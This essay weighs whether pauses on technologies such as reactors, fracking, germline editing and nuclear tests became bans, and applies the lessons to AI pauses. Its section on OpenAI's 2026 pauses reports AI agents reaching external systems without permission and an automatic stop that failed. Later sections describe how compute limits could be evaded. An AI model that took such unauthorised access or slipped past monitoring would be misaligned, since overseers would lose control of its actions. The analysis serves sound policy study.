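Barnett cites American nuclear power, which has not grown since 1990, as an example of a ban through regulation. Strict regulation is one possible explanation for the lack of growth, and high costs and weak demand are others.

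The timing suggests that cost and demand first caused the fall in reactor orders. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis and grew much more slowly afterward, so utilities needed fewer new plants of every kind. High interest rates also raised the cost of reactors more than that of gas or coal plants, because utilities pay most of a reactor's cost before it generates any electricity.

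Regulation still contributed to those costs. Safety rules changed often in the 1970s and 1980s, and builders had to redo finished work while interest built up on their loans. A utility that abandoned a project for financial reasons may have done so partly because of the regulator.

Federal regulators licensed 14 new large reactors between 2012 and 2018. Utilities finished two, at Vogtle, about seven years late and at more than twice the expected cost. They abandoned two in South Carolina after spending about $9 billion, and never started the other ten. Since all 14 had licences, licence refusals can't explain why only two were built. Kaufman, in *States are lifting bans on nuclear power*, attributes the industry's long stall to flat electricity demand and cheap natural gas.

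State moratoria on nuclear plants explain little of the national lack of construction. Kentucky repealed its moratorium in 2017 and still had no nuclear plant in 2026. After decades of building little, the United States had few experienced builders or suppliers, which made the next reactors more expensive. Ending a restriction might not revive an industry that has lost its workforce.

American nuclear power is a weaker example of a regulatory ban than Barnett suggests. Regulation raised the cost of reactors, but cheap gas gave utilities a reason not to pay it. Rules that raise costs are less likely to stop companies that want a product badly enough.

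### From a review to a ban in New York

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, releases gas from shale by pumping in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. In July 2008, Governor David Paterson told New York's environmental department to update its 1992 review of gas drilling so that it covered large-scale fracking. The department issued no permits for such wells during the review. In 2010, Paterson vetoed a bill for a short moratorium because it would also have stopped some conventional drilling, but he ordered the halt on large-scale fracking to continue until the review was finished. His successor, Andrew Cuomo, kept the order.

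The department published drafts in 2009 and 2011, and in 2012 asked the state's health department for its opinion. In December 2014, a month after Cuomo's re-election, the acting health commissioner, Howard Zucker, advised against allowing fracking. He said there was too little evidence to be confident the state could manage the health risks. The environmental department announced a ban the same day and made it official in June 2015.

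Under Zucker's standard, uncertainty counted against lifting the halt. Researchers had studied how several years of drilling in Pennsylvania, which shares the same shale, affected water, air and health, but their studies disagreed or were too small to settle the question. Barnett has a similar worry about AI, although New York could at least study drilling in a neighboring state.

The expected benefits had also shrunk. The price of natural gas fell from about $13 per million British thermal units in mid-2008 to less than $4 by the end of 2014. More than a hundred towns had passed their own bans or moratoria, and in June 2014 the state's highest court upheld their right to do so. Officials estimated that local rules and planned exclusion zones would put 63% of the main shale area off limits even if the state allowed fracking.

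New York landowners along the Pennsylvania border who wanted drilling could see their neighbours on the other side earning royalties. They organised and sued to make the state finish its review, but a judge dismissed the case. In 2013 Chesapeake Energy, a large gas company, gave up its fight to keep its New York leases. A smaller company, Norse Energy, went bankrupt. By 2014, the ban's opponents were weaker than when the review began.

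Until 2020, a new governor of New York could have started another review and reversed the state's fracking ban without the legislature. In April of that year, lawmakers put the ban into statute as part of the state budget, so lifting it now requires the approval of both houses and normally the governor. In 2024, they extended it to fracking with carbon dioxide instead of water. The Swiss Parliament had similarly made clear that its moratorium on genetically modified crops covered gene editing.

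### Heritable changes to the human genome

In the United States, limits on germline editing, which changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm in ways that children can inherit, have lasted through a clause that expires every year. In December 2015, Congress barred the FDA from spending money to acknowledge applications for clinical trials that involve such embryos, so the agency must treat those applications as never received. Congress has kept renewing the clause in spending laws, as it once did with limits on offshore drilling. In 2019, a House subcommittee left it out of a draft, but the full committee restored it within weeks.

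This clause sets no condition for ending the restriction, and it prevents the regulator from examining evidence that might justify ending it. It also blocks mitochondrial replacement, which uses a donor's egg to prevent mothers from passing on certain severe diseases. Britain legalised that treatment in 2015, and doctors in Newcastle reported in 2025 that eight children had been born after it. Americans can therefore see what the restriction prevents. But few families need the treatment, and most couples at risk of passing on other inherited diseases can have embryos screened instead.

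Scientists first asked for a conditional pause on germline editing. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use it in patients until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence sets nearly the same two conditions. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The organisers of the 2023 summit still found heritable editing unacceptable, and in 2025 three professional and industry organisations proposed a ten-year moratorium.

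Better safety data would not satisfy everyone. Many people object that a future child can't consent, or that parents shouldn't choose their children's traits. The requirement for a social consensus lets those objections delay the technology even if it becomes safe.

### Testing the conditions

The table compares the cases on six possible causes of a lasting ban. It leaves out American reactor construction as a whole, which stalled largely without a ban.

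| Possible cause | California reactors | EU crop approvals | New York fracking | US germline editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No expiry date** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it expires yearly |
| **A standard nobody can meet** | So far, because of federal inaction | No, but the demands grew | Arguably, given Zucker's standard | No standard exists |
| **Many veto players** | Yes | Yes | Only since 2020 | Yes, through the spending bill |
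| **Costs people don't notice** | Mostly | Mostly | Not for landowners | Not for affected families |
| **Loss of firms and skills** | Yes | Yes, for cultivation | Yes | Little industry to lose |
| **Moral objections replace safety ones** | No, cost matters more | Partly | No, health remained central | Largely |

No single cause appears in every case. The restriction lasted in all of these cases, so a feature they share might be just as common among restrictions that ended.

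A pause with no expiry date is more likely to become a ban because opponents must win a vote to end it. They sometimes do. Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia all repealed open-ended nuclear restrictions between 2016 and 2022. The Swiss crop moratorium, which has an end date, has lasted longer than several of those restrictions.

An impossible standard also matters less than it seems, because lawmakers can change it, as New Jersey did. It works best when many veto players can block such a change. California's legislature has repeatedly declined to rewrite its condition, which the federal government has failed to meet. As New York shows, a ban doesn't need veto players while the person in charge wants it, but they become important when a new leader wants to lift it.

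A ban is easier to keep when people don't notice what they lose by it, but it can also last when they do. New York's landowners were a minority in a state where most people lived far from the shale. Families who need mitochondrial replacement are an even smaller group. A group's size and whether others sympathise with it seem to matter as much as whether its members know what they are missing.

Moral objections are hardest to answer with research. edie's *EU environment ministers freeze GMO authorisations* (1999) reported that EU ministers agreed in June 1999 to let regulators consider ethics as well as science when assessing genetically modified crops. But moral arguments can also help end a restriction. In California, some politicians who might once have opposed nuclear power now support it because they are concerned about climate change.

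The list leaves out an important cause, the availability of a good substitute. Californians got the same electricity from gas, solar panels and other states. Europeans could buy ordinary maize and import modified feed for their animals. New Yorkers heated their homes with gas from Pennsylvania. The bans had drawbacks, but most people never had to do without the product.

### Which of these would hold for AI

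Under the Sanders–Casar bill, or the separate data-centre bill, an AI pause would have no expiry date, and veto players in the American legislative process could block attempts to lift it. How hard the exit condition would be to meet depends on its wording and, as in California, on who has to act. A company can prepare a safety case itself, but it can't staff a federal department or persuade China to sign a treaty. If ending the pause required either of those, it might continue even after safety researchers had succeeded.

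Firms would leave if they thought permission was unlikely. Suppose a project will be worth 100 units on the day the government allows it, and investors want a yearly return *r*. If there is a chance *p* each year that permission will come, the project's value today is

100 × *p* ÷ (*p* + *r*)

With a required return of 10% and a 5% yearly chance of permission, the project is worth 33 units. If keeping the site and the engineers ready costs 40 units, the company should give up, because staying is worthwhile only if the yearly chance is above 6.7%. The project is worth less if its equipment becomes outdated quickly, because the company then needs a higher return. At a required return of 30%, the project is worth only 40 units even with a 20% yearly chance of permission.

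Staying ready costs AI companies much less than it costs reactor builders, however, because the engineers and chips that would train the next large model can also improve and run existing ones. Unless a pause also stopped this work, the AI industry would keep its lobbyists and most of its skills and money. A loss of firms as severe as the one in American nuclear construction therefore seems unlikely within a few years. A pause on data-centre construction would be more damaging, since builders and equipment suppliers couldn't continue the same work without new sites.

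The losses from an AI pause would be partly visible. Customers have watched each generation of models outperform the last, so they could guess roughly what they were missing, though not which medicine or invention a better model would have produced. Investors would know their losses more precisely, and they are far richer than New York's landowners.

Existing models would partly substitute for the stronger ones a pause prevented. They could still write software and answer questions, so most people's working lives wouldn't get worse when a pause began, which would reduce the pressure to lift it. But they couldn't do tasks that require a stronger model, whereas electricity from a gas plant is as useful as electricity from a reactor. People might get used to existing models if every major country observed the pause, since nobody would have a better one for comparison, but those models would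 suddenly look poor if a foreign company released a much better one.

Moral objections could also outlast safety objections. Some people oppose AI because it might take away meaningful work or concentrate power, or because they think nobody should build a mind superior to humans. Proof that developers could control such a system wouldn't resolve these objections, and it might increase the worry about concentrated power. If the law required strong public support before resumption, as the Future of Life Institute's statement proposes, these objections would still count after the technical problem was solved.

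A pause on AI development seems most likely to become a de facto ban if lifting it depends on a body that has little reason to act, existing models satisfy most customers, and rival countries are bound by the same limits. A domestic pause on frontier training would meet the third condition only if other governments cooperated. Otherwise, large and visible gains abroad would put lawmakers under more pressure to lift it than California's legislature faced over its reactors.

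## Pauses that were lifted, and what made that possible

Scientists, governments and companies have also ended pauses, sometimes within weeks. Two pauses in biology lasted longer, mainly because the rules that replaced them took so long to write. The 1974 halt on recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months, and the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research lasted more than three years, though Barnett counts both among the moratoria that ended quickly.

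### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new genes for toxins. The other would put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. Berg's group feared that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people. They asked colleagues to wait until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. Under the second condition, work could resume without proof that the molecules were harmless.

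The letter had no legal force, but researchers seem to have followed it. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace it. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each level with precautions, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. They kept a few of the most dangerous experiments on hold and let the rest go ahead.

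The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines. Its advisory committee first met the day after the conference. Some biologists protested that an early draft was too lax, and the NIH held a public hearing before it issued the final version in June 1976. The guidelines came 23 months after Berg's letter, but researchers could work under the Asilomar principles in the meantime.

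The guidelines required weakened bacteria for some experiments, so that an escape would do little harm. A strain qualified if laboratory tests showed that no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA outside special laboratory conditions. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss bred a strain that passed, and the NIH certified it at the end of 1976. From 1979, as evidence accumulated that the risks were smaller than Berg's group had feared, the NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages.

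The people who had asked for the pause wanted to do the experiments themselves, so they had a strong incentive to find a way to end it. The organisers of Asilomar also kept the agenda narrow by leaving out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. Critics have complained ever since that scientists settled a public question among themselves. But a broader agenda would have raised moral objections that containment rules could not resolve, like those that have kept the limits on germline editing in place.

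The public did get a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In July 1976, the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to pause the riskier experiments for three months, and it later extended the pause by three more. It appointed a review board of local citizens, who heard from scientists on both sides. In January 1977, the board recommended allowing the work with some precautions beyond the federal ones, and the council wrote those precautions into law the next month. Ordinary citizens with a defined question and a deadline could evidently end a pause.

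### Gain-of-function research

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might help the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments review their rules. The pause lasted a year. When the researchers ended it in January 2013, they asked colleagues who worked in the United States or had American funding to keep waiting until the US government had set its conditions for the research.

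The government imposed its own pause on 17 October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop such work voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects. The NIH later exempted ten of them, so it could relieve the most urgent cases without ending the pause.

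Several groups contributed to the replacement rules. A contractor analysed the risks and benefits, the National Academies held two public meetings, and a federal advisory board of outside experts made its recommendations in May 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017 and said that an agency could lift the pause by adopting a review process that followed the guidance. The Department of Health and Human Services published its review process on 19 December 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day.

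The advisory board had finished its work after 19 months, exactly halfway through the pause. Turning its advice into policy took the other 19 months, which included a change of president. Ending the pause required no vote by a legislature, but the three bodies involved, all in the executive branch, each had to do their part first.

Under the new framework, proposals for the riskiest experiments went to a panel rather than being declared safe. The panel would ask whether the likely benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. It reviewed only a handful of proposals over the next few years.

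The settlement did not last. After the Covid-19 pandemic, many politicians argued that the virus had come from a laboratory and that oversight had been too weak. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the White House had written a stricter policy, which was due within 120 days. The NIH suspended dozens of studies that summer, and the deadline passed in September without a new policy. Under the order, missing the deadline prolongs the suspension.

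### Deepwater drilling

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. On 28 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended deepwater drilling for six months, which stopped work on 33 exploratory wells. A federal judge blocked the order in June because he thought the government had not justified stopping every rig after one had failed. Salazar issued a new order in July with fuller reasons and an end date of 30 November.

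He lifted it on 12 October, seven weeks early. His department had published new safety rules on 30 September, after public meetings with engineers, companies and local officials. The rules required independent engineers to certify parts of a well's design and the equipment meant to seal it in an emergency. The department used an emergency procedure that let the rules take effect before the usual period for public comment. It could therefore finish the rules in four months, whereas the gain-of-function framework took 38.

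Drilling didn't resume at once. Operators also had to show that they could contain a blowout on the seabed, and the equipment for this wasn't ready. The department approved the first permit for the kind of well the moratorium had covered on 28 February 2011, after two industry groups had developed containment systems. That was 139 days after the moratorium ended, slightly longer than the moratorium had lasted. The oil industry called this wait a "permitorium", and the judge who had blocked the first order told the department to decide on several overdue applications. Some rigs had already left for other countries.

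The moratorium's costs fell heavily on Louisiana, where workers, companies and elected officials of both parties demanded its end. But simply giving in would have left Salazar without a defence if another well blew out. With the new rules in place, he could point to what had changed since April.

### The Commerce Department's order

The US government's restriction on access to two of Anthropic's AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was much shorter. According to Daily Sabah, the government imposed it on 12 June 2026 after discovering weaknesses in the models' safeguards against misuse.

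Access came back in two stages. In a letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining restrictions, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The order had lasted 18 days.

According to Frenkel and Swanson's New York Times report on the second letter, Anthropic had promised in return to look for security risks in the models and address them, tell the government about malicious activity, and help it write protocols and standards for these and future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

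Lutnick could therefore lift the restriction before any general standards existed. The president had ordered a voluntary framework for testing frontier models ten days before the restriction began, and Anthropic called for a common method of assessing such weaknesses on the day the restriction ended. A private deal was faster than waiting for either. But it didn't show other companies what they would have to do in the same position, and it committed Lutnick to very little, because he reserved the right to reconsider when "circumstances change."

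### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI twice stopped work on its most capable models in 2026, after incidents in which its AI agents reached external computer systems without permission. The first stop began earlier than its August announcement suggests. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with more restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

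On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place. Some smaller experiments stayed on hold.

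The requirements included stronger isolation for code written by models and closer monitoring of what models did with their tools. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a serious alert. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would use about 20% as much compute as the work it covered. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for investigating the July incident alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

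Another incident occurred on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but an expected automatic stop failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). OpenAI had written new rules and judged them sufficient, but within weeks its safety case's assumption that the model could not reach the live internet proved wrong.

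This time OpenAI stated an exit condition. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reported that by 25 September, OpenAI had paused all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and made further attempts to break its own defences. Confirming the repair was a specific requirement, but OpenAI could decide for itself how much further testing was enough.

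The company resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. Exame counts 11 days from the incident to the restart. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives the same restart date but puts the incident on 2 September, which conflicts with the date that IANS and Exame both cite from OpenAI's report.

OpenAI's testers had found weaknesses in almost all the services that still connected its training systems to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and decided to train its frontier models without internet access. It will keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the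 company didn't describe the improvements it has in mind. The condition for lifting this narrower restriction is therefore vaguer than the condition for ending the pause, which was fairly clear.

Outside testers can help show whether a repair is complete. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The overlap between two independent searches gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose a company finds 100 faults and outsiders find 20, of which the company already knew 15. The company has found three quarters of the outsiders' faults. If it found the same share of all faults, there are about 133, and neither group has found about 28 of them. The true number would be higher if some faults are hard for anyone to find. A regulator could make a limit on the estimated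 number of undiscovered faults one of the conditions for lifting a pause.

### Anthropic's postponement

Anthropic had also paused some training in the summer, after incidents of its own. Fortune (2026) quoted a commentator who welcomed both companies' pauses but wanted them to act before an incident next time. Anthropic did so in November, when it moved pretraining from that month to January 2027. Its chief executive said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision.

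Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic is using the delay to move more than 100 technical employees to safety and security projects, in addition to dozens it had already moved. The company has set up restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. That number measures effort better than safety, because it doesn't indicate how many issues remain. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

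According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic would postpone pretraining again if it needed to. On 3 December, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) still gave January as the start date and reported no effect on models already on sale.

No specific fault prompted the delay, so the company can't end it by fixing one. It will have to judge whether its security and alignment work has reached the "higher standard of safety" it set for itself. Its rivals are usually only a few months behind or ahead, so a second postponement would be harder to sustain than the first.

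### What made lifting possible

The table leaves out the 2025 restrictions on gain-of-function research, which were not lifted by the deadline for their replacement.

| Pause | Length | Who could lift it | A fault with a checkable repair? | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA** | 7 months | The scientists who observed it | Partly, through containment tests | Graded precautions, later official guidelines |
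| **H5N1 experiments** | 12 months | The researchers, though some needed their governments' approval | No | National funding rules |
| **Gain-of-function funding** | 38 months | Federal agencies, following White House guidance | No | Case-by-case review |
| **Deepwater drilling** | 4.5 months, then 4.5 more without permits | The Interior Secretary | Largely | New equipment and safety rules |
| **Fable 5 and Mythos 5** | 18 days | The Commerce Secretary | Yes | Promises by Anthropic |
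| **OpenAI, summer** | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI | Partly | Stricter isolation and monitoring |
| **OpenAI, September** | 11 days | OpenAI | Yes | Training without internet access |
| **Anthropic's pretraining** | At least 6 weeks, still in force | Anthropic | No | Not yet known |

None of these pauses needed a legislature to end it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. People who work together every day can decide much faster than Congress. Having few decision-makers makes a quick end possible but doesn't guarantee it. In New York, a governor who could have allowed fracking kept the halt in force.

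Having a fix that can be tested seems to matter more for how quickly a pause is lifted. The shortest pauses followed a known weakness that engineers could fix and test. The gain-of-function pause lasted much longer. The paused experiments were meant to find out how a virus could become more dangerous, so no fix could remove the danger, and officials had to decide how much risk the knowledge was worth.

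If a government paused AI because a future system might escape human control, the pause would be closer to the one on gain-of-function research. The government could check that a laboratory had fixed its network, but it would still have to judge the risk of a system nobody had built. A review panel like the one from 2017 is one possible solution, because that panel let the gain-of-function pause end without anyone having to judge the risk of every experiment at once.

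Replacement rules helped end most of these pauses, and how long the government pauses lasted depended largely on how long the rules took to write. People who wanted work to resume, or who were under pressure from those who did, usually wrote the quickest rules. They had the knowledge and the motive to finish, but also a motive to require too little. OpenAI's experience in September is a reason to worry about this. Slower rules written by outside experts aren't necessarily better. The gain-of-function framework took over three years, and its critics still thought it far too weak.

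No one proved that the activity was safe in any of these cases. Scientists contained their bacteria, officials reviewed experiments, and companies added safeguards, and they accepted that some risk remained. This is evidence against Barnett's assumption that a safety condition would in effect require proof, though the people ending these pauses mostly feared harms smaller than the loss of control over AI.

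We also can't infer from these cases how likely a pause is to end, because all of them ended. The Swiss government has also been writing replacement rules, but its crop moratorium is still in place after more than twenty years.

### Why a few weeks are different from a few years

The AI pauses of 2026 are weak evidence about whether a government could lift a pause lasting years, because they were so short that almost no compute overhang formed. The next table applies the earlier illustrative growth rates, in which chips and methods both improve during a pause, to the lengths of several pauses described here.

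| If a general pause on AI training lasted | Effective compute would grow by a factor of | Normal progress released |
|---|---|---|
| **11 days**, like OpenAI's in September | 1.04 | 6 days |
| **6 weeks**, like Anthropic's | 1.18 | 3 weeks |
| **7 months**, like recombinant DNA | 2.3 | 4 months |
| **38 months**, like gain-of-function | 98 | 20 months |

An official who lifted a pause after 11 days would have no more reason to fear the next model than if there had been no pause. After a 38-month pause, the first new system might be almost two years of normal progress ahead of the last one. The Commerce order could not have caused a jump in capability, since customers got back the same two models they had lost.

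The company pauses were also partial. On 7 August, OpenAI put extra security restrictions on Astra, its upcoming model. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had used roughly a quarter of the computing power in the training and experiments that OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

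Over a longer pause, this kind of substitution would add to the overhang. OpenAI concludes that anyone debating the pace of AI should also ask how restricted compute will be used. A regulator could, for example, require companies to use some of it for safety research, which in Gan's model makes a pause far more valuable.

Short pauses also end before the politics can change. OpenAI did not have to decide whether to keep a team idle for another year, and its investors had no time to move their money elsewhere. The people who stopped the work were still in charge when it restarted. If a pause lasted several years, some of the officials who began it would probably leave office before it ended.

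The two biology pauses lasted longer, but neither is a good test of whether progress jumps when a pause ends. Genetic engineering advanced quickly after the 1976 guidelines, and by 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria. But the field was new and already moving fast before the pause, and most of its experiments never stopped. Virologists had better tools for reading and making DNA in 2017 than in 2014, so something like an overhang may have formed there. If so, it had little chance to cause a jump, because the riskiest proposals had to pass the new panel one at a time.

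## How rivals and cheaper training can end a pause

A pause can end without anyone lifting it. A rival state may resume development, which leaves the others little reason to hold back. Training may also come to need so little computing power that developers can build a forbidden system on equipment too small for inspectors to notice. The rule would then remain in force but prevent very little.

### The nuclear test moratorium

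The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed two years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned only some of the tests that the moratorium had stopped. Matthew Barnett nevertheless counts the moratorium among the pauses that became bans, because the treaty followed it.

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the other nuclear powers to do the same. It had just finished an intense series of tests, and the United States was about to start one. In *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, President Dwight Eisenhower (1958) complained about the timing and about the condition that let the Soviet Union resume testing if the American series went ahead.

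Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and agreed that governments could police a test ban. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) responded by offering to stop testing for one year from the start of treaty talks, as long as the Soviet Union did not test. He would then renew the halt a year at a time if an inspection system was working and the two sides were making progress on wider arms control. Officials also discussed a nine-month halt, but according to Goodpaster, in *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, the United States would then seem to be stopping only until its next test series was ready.

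The talks opened on 31 October 1958, and the United States and Britain stopped testing. The Soviet Union carried on for a few days. Eisenhower (1958) pointed out in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that this released the United States from its offer, but he kept the halt going. None of the three countries tested again for almost three years.

They never set up the inspection system. When the one-year American halt on nuclear testing ran out in 1959, Eisenhower extended it by two months, over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. TIME reported that the halt was seriously hindering their research on compact weapons with less fallout. In December, *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (Eisenhower, 1959) announced that the commitment would lapse. The United States would be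 free to test but promised to announce any resumption in advance, and its laboratories would continue developing weapons. The American halt lasted another 20 months, with no commitment beyond that promise. France, which had never joined the halt, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government said it would resume nuclear testing. The White House (1961) called Berlin a pretext and recalled its negotiator from Geneva. The first Soviet test came on 1 September, after many months of secret preparation, and more than 40 others followed within two months, according to President John F. Kennedy's speech *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962). American officials estimated the largest explosion at 58 megatons. The usual estimate today is about 50, still the largest nuclear explosion ever.

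Kennedy authorised underground tests four days after the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. American tests in the atmosphere did not begin until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had resumed. Kennedy said the United States could not have stayed ready to test, because top scientists won't concentrate on an experiment that may never take place. By the usual counts, the two countries carried out about 110 tests in 1958, none in 1959 or 1960, and about 175 in 1962, the busiest year of nuclear testing in history.

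Part of this surge in testing was probably the kind of rush that people fear at the end of an AI pause. Weapons laboratories had kept working during the moratorium, and once testing resumed they could try out the designs they had accumulated. But Kennedy said that American scientists had analysed their 1958 results repeatedly and could learn no more from them, so the halt had held back methods as well as tests. He judged that the Soviet series did not by itself give the Soviet Union superiority, though it would supply Soviet laboratories with data for the next two or three years. The number of tests therefore rose much faster than the weapons improved. The Berlin crisis would probably have increased testing even without the moratorium.

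After 1961, Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium on nuclear testing without inspection. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so he insisted on a limited number of visits to suspicious sites (Kennedy, 1962, *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection*). The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on these visits. In January 1963, Kennedy postponed underground tests in Nevada while talks continued, but he ruled out another indefinite halt (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*).

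That August, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions without entering their territory. Underground tests stayed legal, and the two superpowers conducted more than a thousand of them over the next three decades.

### How a compute limit wears away

A large explosion in the atmosphere is no easier to hide now than it was in 1963. Training an AI system gets easier to hide every year, because better methods reduce the compute it takes. Suppose that some dangerous capability takes a run of *C* operations when a pause begins, and that methods become more efficient by a factor of *a* each year. After *t* years, the same capability takes

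*C* ÷ *a*ᵗ

operations. If efficiency triples every year, a run that needs 10²⁶ operations today needs about 4 × 10²³ after five years (10²⁶ ÷ 243).

The table shows how long it would take for such a run to fall below two limits from earlier proposals. The Sanders–Casar bill sets its limit at 10²⁵ operations, which the table assumes nobody adjusts. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires inspectors' approval above 10²² operations.

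| Yearly growth in efficiency | Operations needed after five years | Years until the run falls below 10²⁵ | Years until it falls below 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.6×** | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.9 | 19.6 |
| **3×** | 4.1 × 10²³ | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| **10×** | 10²¹ | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| **60×** | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.6 | 2.2 |

The bottom row is an extreme case, because the 60-fold estimate covers only capabilities that others have already reached. But if the dangerous system already existed when the pause began, a rate above threefold would be quite possible.

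The number of chips a training run needs matters as much to an inspector as the number of operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, or about 1.3 × 10²² a year. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 8,000 of these chips for a year, at a site so large that inspectors could hardly miss it. With threefold progress each year, the same run would occupy 33 chips after five years, which fit in one room, and a single chip after a little over eight years.

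A regulator can keep lowering the limit, as the head of the new department would under the Sanders–Casar bill. Each reduction brings more harmless work under the rule and requires inspectors to cover more sites, including smaller ones. The regulator could also restrict research into better methods, which would slow the erosion as well as shrink the jump.

### What governments would have to watch

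Peter Barnett (2026) asks in *The Closing Window* whether governments would still be able to restrain AI if they decided to in a few years. He works at MIRI, which drafted the treaty, and is not the Matthew Barnett who wrote the 2023 essay. Most of the developments Peter Barnett describes could also undo a pause already in force.

He lists 15 ways to lose control. Chips may spread to places nobody tracks, for example through smuggling or stockpiling by governments that expect a ban. Developers may learn to split one large run among many small clusters that are each legal. Researchers may find methods that need far less compute. He considers five of the 15 almost impossible to reverse, all of them involving methods or models that people can copy, but he thinks governments could reverse the lobbying power of AI companies or a state's refusal to admit inspectors.

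In his account, the most serious loss would come if someone created a dangerous model. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few can run it. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training produces many copies along the way. A government that deleted its copies could not prove to a rival that it had done so. Once such a model existed, limiting training would not be enough, and inspectors would have to monitor how people used even small clusters.

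Peter Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, and concludes that governments should act early. He wants them to track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, and develop ways to check what chips are being used for. His ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement, and his employer campaigns for a halt. Still, it is hard to dispute his point that a government can change its mind about inspections but can't erase knowledge of a training method once it has spread.

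Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, grade the technological readiness of 35 measures that a halt might need. They find no technical obstacle to 15, think 12 need significant work, and say 8 lack a working prototype. The table gives examples of the most and least ready measures.

| What governments would watch | No technical obstacle | No working prototype |
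|---|---|---|
| **Where chips are** | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | Chips that securely report their own location |
| **Chip factories** | Spotting new ones, confirming that one has shut | Checking that new chips contain monitoring features |
| **How people use chips** | Controls at the data centre | Monitoring through chips or software, oversight of home computers |
| **AI projects** | Reporting rules, outside tests, whistleblowers, spying | Automated auditors |
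| **The spread of models** | Limits on access and open release | Models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses |
| **Research** | Tracking leading researchers | None |

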